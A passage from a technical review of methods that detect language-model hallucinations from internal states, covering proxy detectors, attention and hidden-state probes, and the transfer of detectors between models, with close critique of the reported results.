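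Only the detector's last step is compact. Each autoencoder has about 940 million weights, and HalluSAE needs 13 of them, which together have more parameters than the language model. Evidence for the approach on models other than Gemma is mixed, and one audit of hallucination detectors found no consistent benefit from sparse-autoencoder features.

*Ghost Tracks* uses the same features differently, measuring how strongly several of them compete across the layers. Its detector is based on the idea that one feature dominates in a factual answer, while several remain active in a hallucinated one. On HaluEval questions, its AUROC was 90.3% for Phi-2, but only 72.2% for GPT-2 Medium and 65.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

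### Does the label fit?

HalluSAE's most readable feature, number 9659 in layer 27, activates on answers that wrongly give the year 1993. The ten answers that activated it most were all hallucinations. But Chen, Fan and colleagues had searched their top 50 features for ones whose strongest examples were all hallucinations, so any feature they selected this way would show the same result.

The feature may represent the year 1993 rather than hallucination. The selection formula gives a high score to any feature that raises the wrong token, so it can't distinguish between the two in a dataset where 1993 is usually wrong. Testing the feature on questions whose correct answer is 1993 would distinguish them. If the feature is just as active on those questions, the "hallucination" label is wrong, however well the detector performs. The corresponding test for H-neurons would compare answers to the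 same question.

A label such as "hallucination-driving" also implies causation. If the label is right, switching the unit off should improve the model's accuracy more than switching off random units does. Chen, Fan and colleagues did not test this with their features. Two of the neuron studies did, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Study | What the model had to produce | Unchanged | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off |
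|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues | TriviaQA answers (Gemma) | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| | BioASQ answers (MedGemma) | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Chen, Quan and colleagues | Titles | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| | Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| | Years | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| | Venues | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| | DOIs (permanent identifiers) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Removing the neurons lowered accuracy slightly. Cavus and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because the difference from the unchanged model was significant. However, removing neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy.

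Only the citation study shows clear gains, of about six points each for titles and authors. With roughly 100 references per condition, each gain amounts to about six references. The random control is also puzzling, since switching off at most a few hundred randomly chosen neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the score on titles by 16 points. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but it also reduced correct author lists to zero. That looks more like general damage than a fault specific to titles, and no run amplified random neurons to the same degree for comparison.

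Two other attempts found no clear effect. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the neurons chosen for each domain in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance. Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted changes with controls in 16 combinations of model and medical dataset and found no significant difference in any, although some of the datasets had too few hallucinations for a sensitive test.

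Random neurons are a fairly easy control to beat, because most of them have little to do with the answer. Cavus and colleagues propose a harder control for future work, in which they would change neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If changing the correlated neurons has the same effect, the label applies to the whole group rather than specifically to the neuron that the L1 penalty happened to keep.

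## Small mixed feature sets read by a separate model

A classifier built on nine neurons of Llama-3.1-8B cannot check an answer from a commercial model, because outsiders cannot access that model's neurons. Several research groups therefore run a second, usually small, model over the finished answer and take their features from that second model's trace, not from the generator, the model that wrote the answer. Many of these detectors mix several kinds of feature, since attention, hidden states and probabilities may each reveal different errors.

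### Eight kinds of feature from the generator

HaluProbe, which Wang and colleagues presented in February 2025, is an early mixed set that still depends on the generator. It divides the model's work into three stages, each with its own features:

| Stage | Part of the model | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Attention | Lookback ratio, attention entropy |
| Query | Feed-forward layers | Last hidden state, neuron activations, entropy of the activations |
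| Generation | Logits | Lowest token probability, worst token rank, joint probability of all tokens |

Some of these features are long lists of numbers, such as the hidden state and the lookback ratio, which has one value per head. The lookback ratio is defined here as the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier tokens. This equals one minus the token's attention to itself, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Unlike the ratio in Lookback Lens, it doesn't separate attention to the source from attention to the answer.

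Wang and colleagues first trained a classifier on each feature alone. Guessing would be right about half the time. With Llama-2-7B, the classifier using the lookback ratio was correct on 75% of HaluEval answers and 83% of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and the one using the hidden state was correct on 76% and 74%. Accuracy was about 60% on both datasets with attention entropy, and between 53% and 63% with the three probability features.

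Accuracy with all the features combined depended heavily on the choice of tokens. Pooling over the whole answer gave 51% to 52%, while testing overlapping windows of four tokens gave 85% to 87%.

No feature transferred between summaries and HaluEval. Training on one and testing on the other gave 50% to 57% accuracy. The lookback ratio did somewhat better from summaries to Natural Questions, at 66%. The paper's transfer figures for a second model, Vicuna-7B, are exact copies of the Llama-2 figures, so the evidence covers only one model.

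### How a proxy detector works

A proxy detector joins the source text, the question and the finished answer into one sequence and runs a frozen model over it once, using teacher forcing. It summarises the model's internal trace over the answer's tokens and passes the result to a classifier. Only the classifier needs training, and the labelled answers used to train it can come from any model.

With this arrangement, the generator can be a closed model, one detector can cover several generators, and a small proxy takes much less computation than a second run of a large generator. But the proxy's trace doesn't record the generator's uncertainty. If the generator gave two dates similar probabilities before writing one of them, the finished text may show no sign of it.

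*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from either that model or another one processing the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage over the best alternative. However, two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe trained on another model's states could do well by predicting that model's errors. On questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The probes used only states from processing the question, so the experiment could not measure uncertainty that arises while a model writes its answer.

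The loss may be smaller when the source text is available, because the proxy then has the same evidence as the generator. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the token where a hallucination starts. They report that a proxy's hidden states can match or beat the generator's own, even when the proxy is smaller. But the generator's own states were a weak baseline, with an F1 of at most 0.35 for the starting token across the three generators.

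Most proxy detectors look for contextual hallucinations, not factual ones. For *RAGTruth* (2024), the paper behind the field's most common benchmark, human annotators marked passages that conflict with the supplied text or have no basis in it. Studies that need a yes-or-no label usually count an answer as hallucinated if it contains any marked passage. By that rule, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates on RAGTruth's questions from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

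Without a source, the proxy has to rely on its own knowledge, so its size should matter more. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) fits this expectation. Its probes, which include small trainable additions to the model, detected hallucinations in text from other models. Probes built on larger models consistently did better.

### One direction at the final full stop

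O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, reduced the proxy's trace to one number. They ran a frozen Gemma-2 model over a source text and a continuation, then fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the final full stop. The score depends only on how far that state lies along the direction the regression learned.

F1 was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, five to eight points higher than for a classifier that uses lookback ratios. A direction fitted to one of these news datasets performed almost as well when tested on the other, while the score of a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

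These scores are probably too high for ordinary use, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. They told a GPT-4.1 model to invent a detail when writing the hallucinated sentences and to stay close to the article when writing the faithful ones. A probe could learn to recognise the style that each instruction produces. They also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 stories in which the last sentence may contradict an earlier fact, for example when a bald man goes for a haircut. F1 on ContraTales was 0.75, or 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

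They also tested the direction by adding it to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as the model summarised articles. Adding a large positive multiple raised the hallucination rate to 86%, and a large negative one brought it to 35% but made the summaries highly repetitive. In a separate test on a million passages of general text, the passages with the lowest probe scores were also repetitive. The direction may therefore partly distinguish new wording from repeated wording, which is easier than distinguishing unsupported claims from supported ones.

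### Eighteen signals and up to 2,135 inputs

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues took the opposite approach and collected 18 signals from each proxy. Two of them have a separate value for every attention head, and two have one for every layer:

| Signals | What they measure | Inputs with LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attention to the source and attention entropy, per head | 2,048 |
| 2 | Size of the residual stream and of the feed-forward output, per layer | 64 |
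| 14 | Everything else | 23 |

The last row includes logit-lens readings at four depths, the answer's perplexity, its length relative to the source, and the share of words the two have in common. The length ratio and word overlap come from the text alone, without the proxy. Three other signals are the minimum, variance and trend of attention to the source across tokens. The row also includes the score from HHEM, a separate hallucination detector made by Vectara.

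The authors assembled 72,135 labelled examples from five datasets and used 70% of them for training. Their classifier combines logistic regression with three methods based on decision trees. They tested seven proxy models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The best F1 on RAGTruth was 0.717, from a classifier trained only on 10,563 RAGTruth answers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the proxy. With the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, training on the same answers gave 0.706, although the main results list 0.700. The classifier trained on all five datasets scored 0.684 and 0.682 with the same two proxies.

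Singh and colleagues compare these results with ReDeEP, a detector that works inside the generator. Their best AUROC for each proxy was 81% to 84%, eight to ten points above the 73% they cite for ReDeEP. However, ReDeEP's published results vary by generator. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, cite 82.4% for answers from Llama-2-13B, a figure that would remove most of the lead.

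The test answers also came from RAGTruth's official training set, in which each source text has six answers from different generators. Singh and colleagues do not mention keeping all the answers to a source text in the same split. If they split the data answer by answer, each test answer had a more than 99% chance of sharing its source text with at least one training answer.

The two per-head attention signals account for more than 88% of the total importance in a random forest, where importance measures how much each input helps the trees separate the classes. They also supply 85% to 96% of the inputs, depending on the proxy, so they would have about the same share of importance if every input were equally useful. The high share is therefore weak evidence that attention contains nearly all the useful information. Removing the attention signals and retraining the classifier would be a fairer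 test.

Another striking figure has a similar explanation. A weighted sum of the heads' attention to the source, with weights fitted to labels, beat the plain average by 43 to 52 AUROC points. The gain was 52 points for Pythia-1.4B, so the plain average must have scored below 50%. We would expect this if the model attends less to the source when it hallucinates, but the score treated more attention as evidence of hallucination. The full detector scored 82% with this proxy. If the weighted sum scored no higher, reversing the sign of the average would have cut the weighted sum's lead from 52 points to 12 or less.

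The best AUROC varied by only 2.3 points across the seven proxies, although the largest has 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA scored about half a point higher than the 8-billion one, a gap too small to interpret on some 2,260 answers. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection that was not in the training data, AUROC fell to between 73% and 77%.

The study doesn't show that its results hold regardless of which model generated the answers. It reports separate scores for GPT-4, Mistral-7B and four other generators, but the processed data did not record which model wrote each answer. The study instead used six artificial groups of 377 answers, so the scores don't correspond to the generators named in their labels.

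### Collecting attention features without the attention map

Attention features are awkward to extract from long texts. In a layer with 32 heads, the attention maps for 4,000 tokens take about a gigabyte. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, avoids storing them by processing each map in small tiles and discarding each tile after use. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) showed how to collect summaries for a detector during this processing.

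An attention weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and that sum is unknown until the last tile. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running sum. It also divides everything by the largest exponential so far, so that the numbers don't become too large for the computer to represent, and rescales the sum whenever a larger exponential appears.

Prompt mass, the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompt, needs just one more running sum, which includes only the prompt tokens. Suppose an answer token attends to three prompt tokens and to itself. The exponentials are 2, 4 and 8 for the prompt tokens and 2 for the token itself, and each tile holds two of them:

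| | After the first tile | After the second tile |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials in the tile | 2 (prompt), 4 (prompt) | 8 (prompt), 2 (itself) |
| Largest so far | 4 | 8 |
| Sum over all tokens | 2/4 + 4/4 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 4/8 + 8/8 + 2/8 = 2 |
| Sum over prompt tokens | 2/4 + 4/4 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 4/8 + 8/8 = 1.75 |

The prompt mass is 1.75/2 = 0.875. The direct calculation, (2 + 4 + 8)/16, gives the same result but requires all four values at once. The lookback ratio can be calculated from the prompt mass and the token counts.

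Entropy works in a similar way. If s is a token's score and Z is the sum of all the exponentials, then ln p = s − ln Z, and so

H = −Σ p ln p = ln Z − Σ p s

The program needs only a running sum of the scores, weighted by their exponentials.

Sink scores take more computation because they average the attention that one token receives from many later tokens, each with its own Z. By the time the program has the last Z, it has discarded the tiles, so it must compute their scores again. Some graph features need the whole map, so none of these methods can compute them.

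When Volodichev and colleagues extracted everything that five published detectors need from all heads and layers of Qwen3-8B, one pass took 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. The percentage falls largely because the program has a fixed overhead of about 60 milliseconds. For the same reason, the percentage is higher for small proxies. With Qwen3-0.6B, it was about 170% at 2,000 tokens and 6% at 35,000, although a plain pass at 2,000 tokens takes less than a tenth of a second. On one text of 7,200 tokens, the features took 23 MiB of memory instead of 2.1 GiB.

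### Comparing attention, logits and hidden states

The proxy produces hidden states and logits on every pass anyway, so attention features are worth the extra time only if they improve detection. Volodichev and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and four blocks of features:

- **7 attention features** from a few heads that specialise in copying earlier text. They describe how concentrated the attention is and how much of it goes to the opening token.
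- **9 logit features**, such as the lowest probability of any answer token.
- **64 hidden-state features**, which are principal components of the middle layer's mean and standard deviation over the answer.
- **64 sink features**, which are principal components of the largest sink scores from every head.

The lookback ratio was among the 22 candidates for the first block, but the selection procedure dropped it. Some of the logit features are hard to explain, such as the highest value that the 49th most likely token reaches.

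The three benchmarks were RAGTruth's questions, TRIVIA+ and HaluBench, which was filtered because many of its labels could be guessed from answer length. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. Each cell gives F1 and then AUROC, both in percent. The last row shows Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of nine prompted model judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

| Features | Inputs | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
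|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 7 | 50.3 / 83.8 | 63.1 / 65.2 | 54.5 / 66.6 |
| Logits | 9 | 46.7 / 79.3 | 64.2 / 66.1 | 51.8 / 69.6 |
| Attention and logits | 16 | 54.1 / 85.9 | 65.6 / 68.0 | 54.3 / 70.6 |
| Hidden states | 64 | 56.6 / 86.9 | 74.2 / 84.6 | 63.4 / 80.7 |
| Attention and hidden states | 71 | 54.7 / 86.6 | 74.4 / 84.6 | 63.9 / 80.6 |
| Sinks | 64 | 58.3 / 87.2 | 76.9 / 87.1 | 61.6 / 80.1 |
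| Sinks and hidden states | 128 | 56.6 / 87.5 | 77.6 / 87.7 | 67.4 / 82.0 |
| Best judge | – | 62.3 / 90.9 | 75.5 / 85.9 | 65.5 / 78.6 |

The seven attention features came within about three AUROC points of the hidden states on RAGTruth's questions, but trailed them by 14 to 19 points on the other two benchmarks. A very small set can therefore look sufficient on one benchmark and fall well short on another, even after retraining.

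Attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and proxy, four on RAGTruth and two on HaluBench, and never significantly lowered it. In two of the RAGTruth cases, the improvement was only over the nine logit features, which are a weak baseline. Gains over hidden states were significant in four combinations. Adding the seven attention features to a detector that already had both hidden states and logits produced no significant gain in any combination. The significance tests correct for testing 12 combinations, but separately for each of the four additions tried.

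The 4-billion-parameter proxy beat the best judge on HaluBench and TRIVIA+ in both F1 and AUROC. On RAGTruth's questions, the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy reached an F1 of 63.7%, just above the judge's 62.3%, but no proxy came close to the judge's AUROC of 90.9%. The F1 lead is fragile because it comes from the best of nine feature combinations on a test set with only 150 distinct questions.

Probing a model detected hallucinations much better than prompting it to judge answers. When Volodichev and colleagues prompted Qwen3-0.6B as a judge, its AUROC was 47% to 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier on the same model's hidden states and sinks scored 80% to 87%. However, the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the prompt contained at most eight examples.

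The definitions of the attention, logit and hidden-state features were chosen once, using TRIVIA+ and the 4-billion-parameter proxy, and then kept fixed. The scaling, projections, classifier and threshold were refitted for each benchmark and proxy. The number of attention heads was also chosen again each time, and was 16 or 32 on RAGTruth and one on HaluBench. These results show that the same method can be useful across several benchmarks and proxies, but they don't test whether a detector fitted in one setting works in another without refitting.

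### A simpler probe and the role of projection

Rathmayr and colleagues used hidden states alone instead of a mixture of features. Their proxies, which they call observers, were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. For each answer, they averaged a middle layer's hidden states over the answer's tokens, standardised the entries and projected them onto 512 principal components. They then fitted a logistic regression to the results. More than a year earlier, O'Neill and colleagues had also probed a model that had not written the answer, although Rathmayr and colleagues believed that no one had done so before them.

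The probes were trained on RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and scored 87.9% to 89.4% AUROC on its 2,700 test answers. The larger version of LettuceDetect, the text encoder that Shapiro and colleagues used as a baseline for HALT, scored 86.4%. At the default threshold, LettuceDetect had a higher F1 than the probes, 79.2% compared with 73.8% to 76.3%. A weighted average of the two detectors' scores had an AUROC of 92.4%, so the two make partly different mistakes.

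The probes scored 85.8% to 87.0% on RAGTruth's questions alone. Volodichev and colleagues' seven attention features scored 83.8% to 85.6% on nearly the same test questions, with far fewer inputs.

The choice of tokens mattered here too. In a smaller training experiment, averaging over the answer's tokens gave 73% to 80%, while using the second-last token gave 63% to 70%. The last token before the answer gave only 52%, which suggests that the probe responds to the answer and not only to the difficulty of the source.

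The number 512 might suggest that information about hallucination occupies about 512 directions. Rathmayr and colleagues tested other widths, with the following AUROC in percent:

| Observer | Entries in the hidden state | All entries | 256 components | 512 components | 1,024 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 81.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
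| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 78.6 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 88.2 |

The full hidden state contains everything in the components, so its lower scores must come from how the classifier is fitted. With 5,120 weights and 15,090 answers, the classifier can fit chance patterns in the training data, and its AUROC on the training answers was as high as 99.95%. Projection reduces the number of weights to 512 and the gap between training and test scores from 9–20 points to about one.

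A stronger penalty on large weights has the same effect. When Rathmayr and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation on the training data, the full hidden state scored 88.6% to 90.0%, slightly above the projected version for every observer. They kept the projection because it works without this search. Once fitted, both versions assign one weight to each entry of the hidden state, so the score is again a position along a single direction. The 512 components are therefore a way to prevent overfitting, and their number is weak evidence of how the model represents hallucination.

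Unlike Singh and colleagues, Rathmayr and colleagues directly tested whether detection depends on the generator. For the 14-billion-parameter observer, AUROC ranged from 81% on GPT-4's answers to 92% on Llama-2-13B's. The average over the six generators was 85.7%, lower than the pooled 89.4%, because a detector can raise its pooled score by recognising which generators hallucinate often. When they left the test generator out of training, performance fell by at most about two points, even when they also left out its source texts. All six generators date from 2023, so these results don't show that the probe works equally well on current models, whose errors may be subtler. The probe also did poorly at a fixed threshold when hallucinations were rarer, with an F1 of only about 40% for the two generators that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers.

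The probes transferred unevenly from RAGTruth to HaluEval. AUROC was 84% to 94% on questions, 68% to 80% on dialogue and 64% to 70% on summaries. The paper notes that RAGTruth has no dialogue. But it does have summaries, and the probes had scored 77% to 84% on those, so a shared task name is evidently not enough to ensure good transfer. The high scores on questions may partly reflect the different lengths of HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers.

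Proxy size had a small effect on RAGTruth in all three studies that varied it. Rathmayr and colleagues' smallest and largest proxies differed by 1.5 points. But on HaluBench, Volodichev and colleagues' detector that used sinks and hidden states improved from 81.4% with the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy to 88.1% with the 8-billion one. Singh and colleagues' advice to use the smallest proxy may apply mainly to texts like RAGTruth's.

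A probe that works for many generators still depends on its observer. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, even a change in numerical precision between training and use lowered AUROC by 2 to 16 points. They expect a probe fitted to one observer to fail on another, but did not test this.

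## Moving a detector from one language model to another

A proxy detector doesn't need to be transferred between models because it always uses the same proxy's trace, but it loses the information in the generator's own trace. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tried to keep the generator's trace. They trained a detector on several models and tested it on model families that were not in its training data. Other researchers have moved detectors to a new model with a fitted linear map, with labelled answers from that model, or without any adjustment.

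### Equal dimensions are not enough

Deng and colleagues began with a pilot study of three models with about 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3. The models' hidden states have the same size, so a detector trained on one model can be applied to states from the others without conversion. The data came from seven benchmarks covering factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and calls to software tools, with up to 1,000 examples from each. They trained on 20% of the examples and tested on the rest.

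It compared SAPLMA, MM (which uses the difference between the average hidden states of true and false answers), and SEP (a probe designed to predict semantic entropy). All three had a high AUROC on the model whose data they were trained on, but close to 50% on the other two. In the main experiment, which used more models, these detectors and LapEigvals averaged between 49.8% and 51.8% on model families they had not been trained on.

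A rotation between the models' coordinates would produce the same failure, so the pilot doesn't show that the models lack a common signal. Sharma and colleagues' LOTUS detector recovered most of its accuracy when they fitted an alignment map between Qwen and LLaMA.

The location of the strongest signal also differs between models. On questions about films, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found it near the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but in the final layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Probes at Mistral's best layer and token position scored about seven points below the best probes for the other two models.

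### How CHORD uses relations

Distances between hidden states can survive a change of coordinates. If two tokens have the states (3, 0) and (0, 4), the distance between them is 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 3) and (−4, 0), and the distance is still 5. CHORD tries to exploit such relations in five steps:

1. **Padding.** CHORD stretches every hidden state to a common length by spreading its entries evenly and filling the gaps with zeros. For example, four entries (a, b, c, d) stretched to six positions become (a, b, 0, c, d, 0).
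2. **Nodes.** It selects some layers and answer tokens and cuts each padded state into blocks of equal size. Every combination of layer, token and block is one node of a graph.
3. **Edges.** It connects every pair of nodes. Each edge records how far apart the two nodes are in layer, token and block number, along with the distance and cosine similarity between their contents.
4. **Attention.** A small attention network lets each node gather information from all the others, using the edges to decide what to take. The program then combines the nodes into one vector and converts it into a probability that the answer is true.
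5. **Held-out training.** At each training step, the procedure sets one source model aside, calculates possible updates from the others, and favours updates that also help on the model it set aside. Deng and colleagues call this meta-learning.

CHORD still depends partly on raw coordinates, because each node contains part of the hidden state and the distances between blocks depend on the coordinates too. For example, if each block has one entry, the two blocks of the state (3, 0) differ by 3. After a 45-degree rotation, the state is (2.1, 2.1) and the two blocks are equal.

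Before building the full detector, Deng and colleagues tested simpler features with fixed formulas for the edges. They trained a small neural network on one model and tested it on another, for five pairs of models. They also measured neighbour overlap, the share of an answer's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. The overlap expected by chance is 0.2%.

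| Features | Neighbour overlap | AUROC on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 3–11% | 47–52% |
| Relations between layers | 10–24% | 56–60% |
| Relations between tokens | 17–30% | 62–67% |
| Relations between blocks | 7–21% | 64–67% |
| All three combined | 15–30% | 69–73% |

The combined features came close to semantic entropy, which scored about 75%. But the relations only supplied the weights for averaging hidden states, so the averages still depend on each model's coordinates. Neighbour overlap can't show whether the coordinates match, because rotating all of a model's states leaves every answer's neighbours unchanged. Relations between blocks had less neighbour overlap than relations between layers but transferred better.

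### CHORD's results

CHORD needs labelled answers from several source models but no examples, labelled or unlabelled, from the new model. It still needs access to the new model's hidden states when it checks an answer. A model judge labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference, and counted explicit refusals as truthful.

The main experiment covered eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. For each target model, CHORD learned only from the other two families. The table gives average AUROC in percent over the eight targets. InterrogateLLM, the strongest method that needs no training, reconstructs the question from the answer and checks whether the result matches the original.

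| Benchmark | InterrogateLLM | CHORD | CHORD without relation-aware attention | CHORD without held-out training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four question-answering sets | 71.0 | 80.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 73.0 | 83.0 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 69.4 | 73.4 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| xLAM (tool calls) | 74.2 | 85.6 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| All seven | 71.5 | 80.4 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

CHORD had the highest score in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average score for each target model ranged from 78.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral to 83.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

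CHORD depends on both of its main components. Without relation-aware attention, it did slightly worse than InterrogateLLM, and without held-out training it was only about one point ahead. Removing the edges between tokens, between layers or between blocks lowered the average to about 76% in each case. The block edges, which depend most directly on coordinates, were therefore about as useful as the others.

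The results may partly reflect question difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same questions, so a detector that learned which questions are hard could transfer well without recognising anything about a particular wrong answer. Each model gave only one answer per question, so the test can't measure within-question AUROC.

Another experiment by Deng and colleagues is consistent with this possibility. They kept the model fixed, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The ordinary detectors, which had scored at chance on new model families, scored between 64% and 68%. CHORD scored 78.0%, slightly below its result on new model families. A new model was therefore harder than a new benchmark for the ordinary detectors, but not for CHORD. However, the two experiments used different training data, and neither changed both the model and the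 benchmark.

### Moving attention features without a map

In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) transferred a detector between two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. HALMES predicts whether the next object named in a caption will be absent from the picture. For each token already written, it records the share of attention that each head gives to the image. It also records four averages: attention to the prompt, attention to earlier caption tokens, the ratio of text to image attention, and attention entropy. This gives 1,156 numbers per token for a model with 36 layers of 32 heads. Each number is then summarized across the tokens in five ways, such as the mean and the maximum, giving 5,780 inputs for a small neural network.

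Hu and colleagues applied a detector trained on one model directly to the other. The table shows the results as percentages. A false alarm is a flagged passage that leads to a correct object.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-8B | Qwen3VL-8B | 91.3 | 86.4 | 12.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3VL-8B | 80.0 | 82.7 | 34.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 87.2 | 19.9 |
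| Qwen3VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 85.7 | 92.9 | 33.6 |

The transferred detectors still rank passages far better than chance, but they flag too many. Hu and colleagues conclude that direct transfer has limited reliability. A new threshold would reduce the false alarms but could not restore the 5 to 11 points of AUROC lost in transfer.

This is direct evidence that some attention features behave similarly in two models, but these two are unusually easy to match because they have the same arrangement of layers and heads and both build on Qwen3 language models. A given head may therefore have developed from similar weights in each. Hu and colleagues trained a new detector for Qwen3.5-9B, which has a different attention design.

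The detector may also use an object's position in the caption. To avoid ambiguous labels, Hu and colleagues discarded every correct object that came after the first hallucinated one, so within each caption the remaining correct objects all come before the hallucinated ones. Average attention per caption token tends to fall as the caption gets longer, so the features indicate roughly where an object appears. This cue could transfer between models even if they shared no sign of hallucination.

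### OmniProbe and the fitted map

OmniProbe, introduced in *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is a detector for individual hallucinated words in answers about images. Its probe takes the source model's middle-layer states as input, compressed to 256 numbers per token. To move the probe to a new model, the researchers run the source model over the new model's answers, with the same images and questions. They match the words by their position in the text and fit a ridge regression from the new model's states to the source model's 256 numbers. Fitting the regression requires no hallucination labels, and only the new model has to run when the detector is in use.

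Shi and colleagues tested transfer in all 30 directions between six models on HalLoc-Instruct, a dataset with inserted errors, and the average F1 was 84.9%. Every model read the same supplied answers through teacher forcing, so the words and labels were identical for all six. The test therefore shows that a linear map can convert one model's representation of a text into another's, but not whether models show the same signs when they make their own mistakes.

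On the models' own answers, the average F1 for each source model was between 49.1% and 53.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from the data, since only 8.5% of the words in those answers are hallucinated and natural errors may be subtler than inserted ones. Comparing the moved probe with a similar probe trained on the target's own labels is a fairer way to measure the performance lost in transfer. The table gives this comparison for transfers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

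| New model | F1, own labels | F1, transferred | AUROC, own labels | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.2 | 53.0 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| InternVL2-4B | 58.0 | 55.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1 | 42.1 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1 | 47.2 | 92.9 | 92.1 |

AUROC hardly changed, while F1 fell by 2 to 12 points. The threshold explains part of the drop in F1. About 16% of LLaVA's words are hallucinated but only 6% of GLM's, so a threshold chosen for LLaVA flags too many of GLM's words. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell for GLM, from 46% to 36%, so the threshold isn't the only cause.

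Pairing words matters a great deal. ComnHallu, an earlier method that aligns the main directions of variation in two models, had an AUROC of 51.6% for the transfer from LLaVA to GLM, compared with 89.9% for OmniProbe. The number of pairs matters less. On HalLoc-Instruct, the average F1 was 78.5% with 100 paired answers and 84.8% with 5,000, almost the same as with the full set of about 80,000.

### Why a map makes the evidence weaker

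If OmniProbe's map worked perfectly, it would turn the new model's states into exactly those the source model has when it reads the same answer. The source probe would then give the same score in both cases:

probe(map(new model's state)) = probe(source model's state)

The detector would be equivalent to using the source model as a proxy. Success therefore shows that the new model's states contain enough information about the text to reconstruct the source model's internal response to it, but the new model may have no hallucination signal of its own. States that recorded only the answer's wording might be enough, if the map were flexible enough to compute that response from the words.

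A linear map limits this kind of reconstruction because it can only form weighted sums, but a map from 4,096 entries to 256 still has about a million fitted coefficients. Transfer without a map rules out reconstruction because the old classifier is applied directly to the new features. If the classifier still works, some of the features have a similar meaning in both models, although that meaning may be as simple as position in a caption.

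A rotation is more constrained than a map fitted by ridge regression, because it can't stretch or shrink individual directions. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used rotations to move probes between six language models from four families. They fitted each rotation on 600 unlabelled sentences of ordinary text. On TruthfulQA, where the probe judges whether a given statement is true, the transferred probes averaged an AUROC of 82%, compared with 87% for the same type of probe trained on the target model.

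More flexible maps reproduced the 600 sentences more accurately but transferred less well, so a good fit between two models is not enough to show that a detector will transfer. Across four tasks, rotations had a median AUROC of 88%, while ridge regression and three nonlinear maps scored between 81% and 85%. Alpman and Altun explain that ridge regression shrinks directions that vary little in ordinary text, even when the probe depends on them. OmniProbe may avoid much of this problem by fitting its map on the same kind of answers that it later checks.

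Good transfer does not show that two models represent a property along the same direction. On a task based on mathematics problems, the rotated probe kept about 95% of the target probe's advantage over guessing, even though the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.13.

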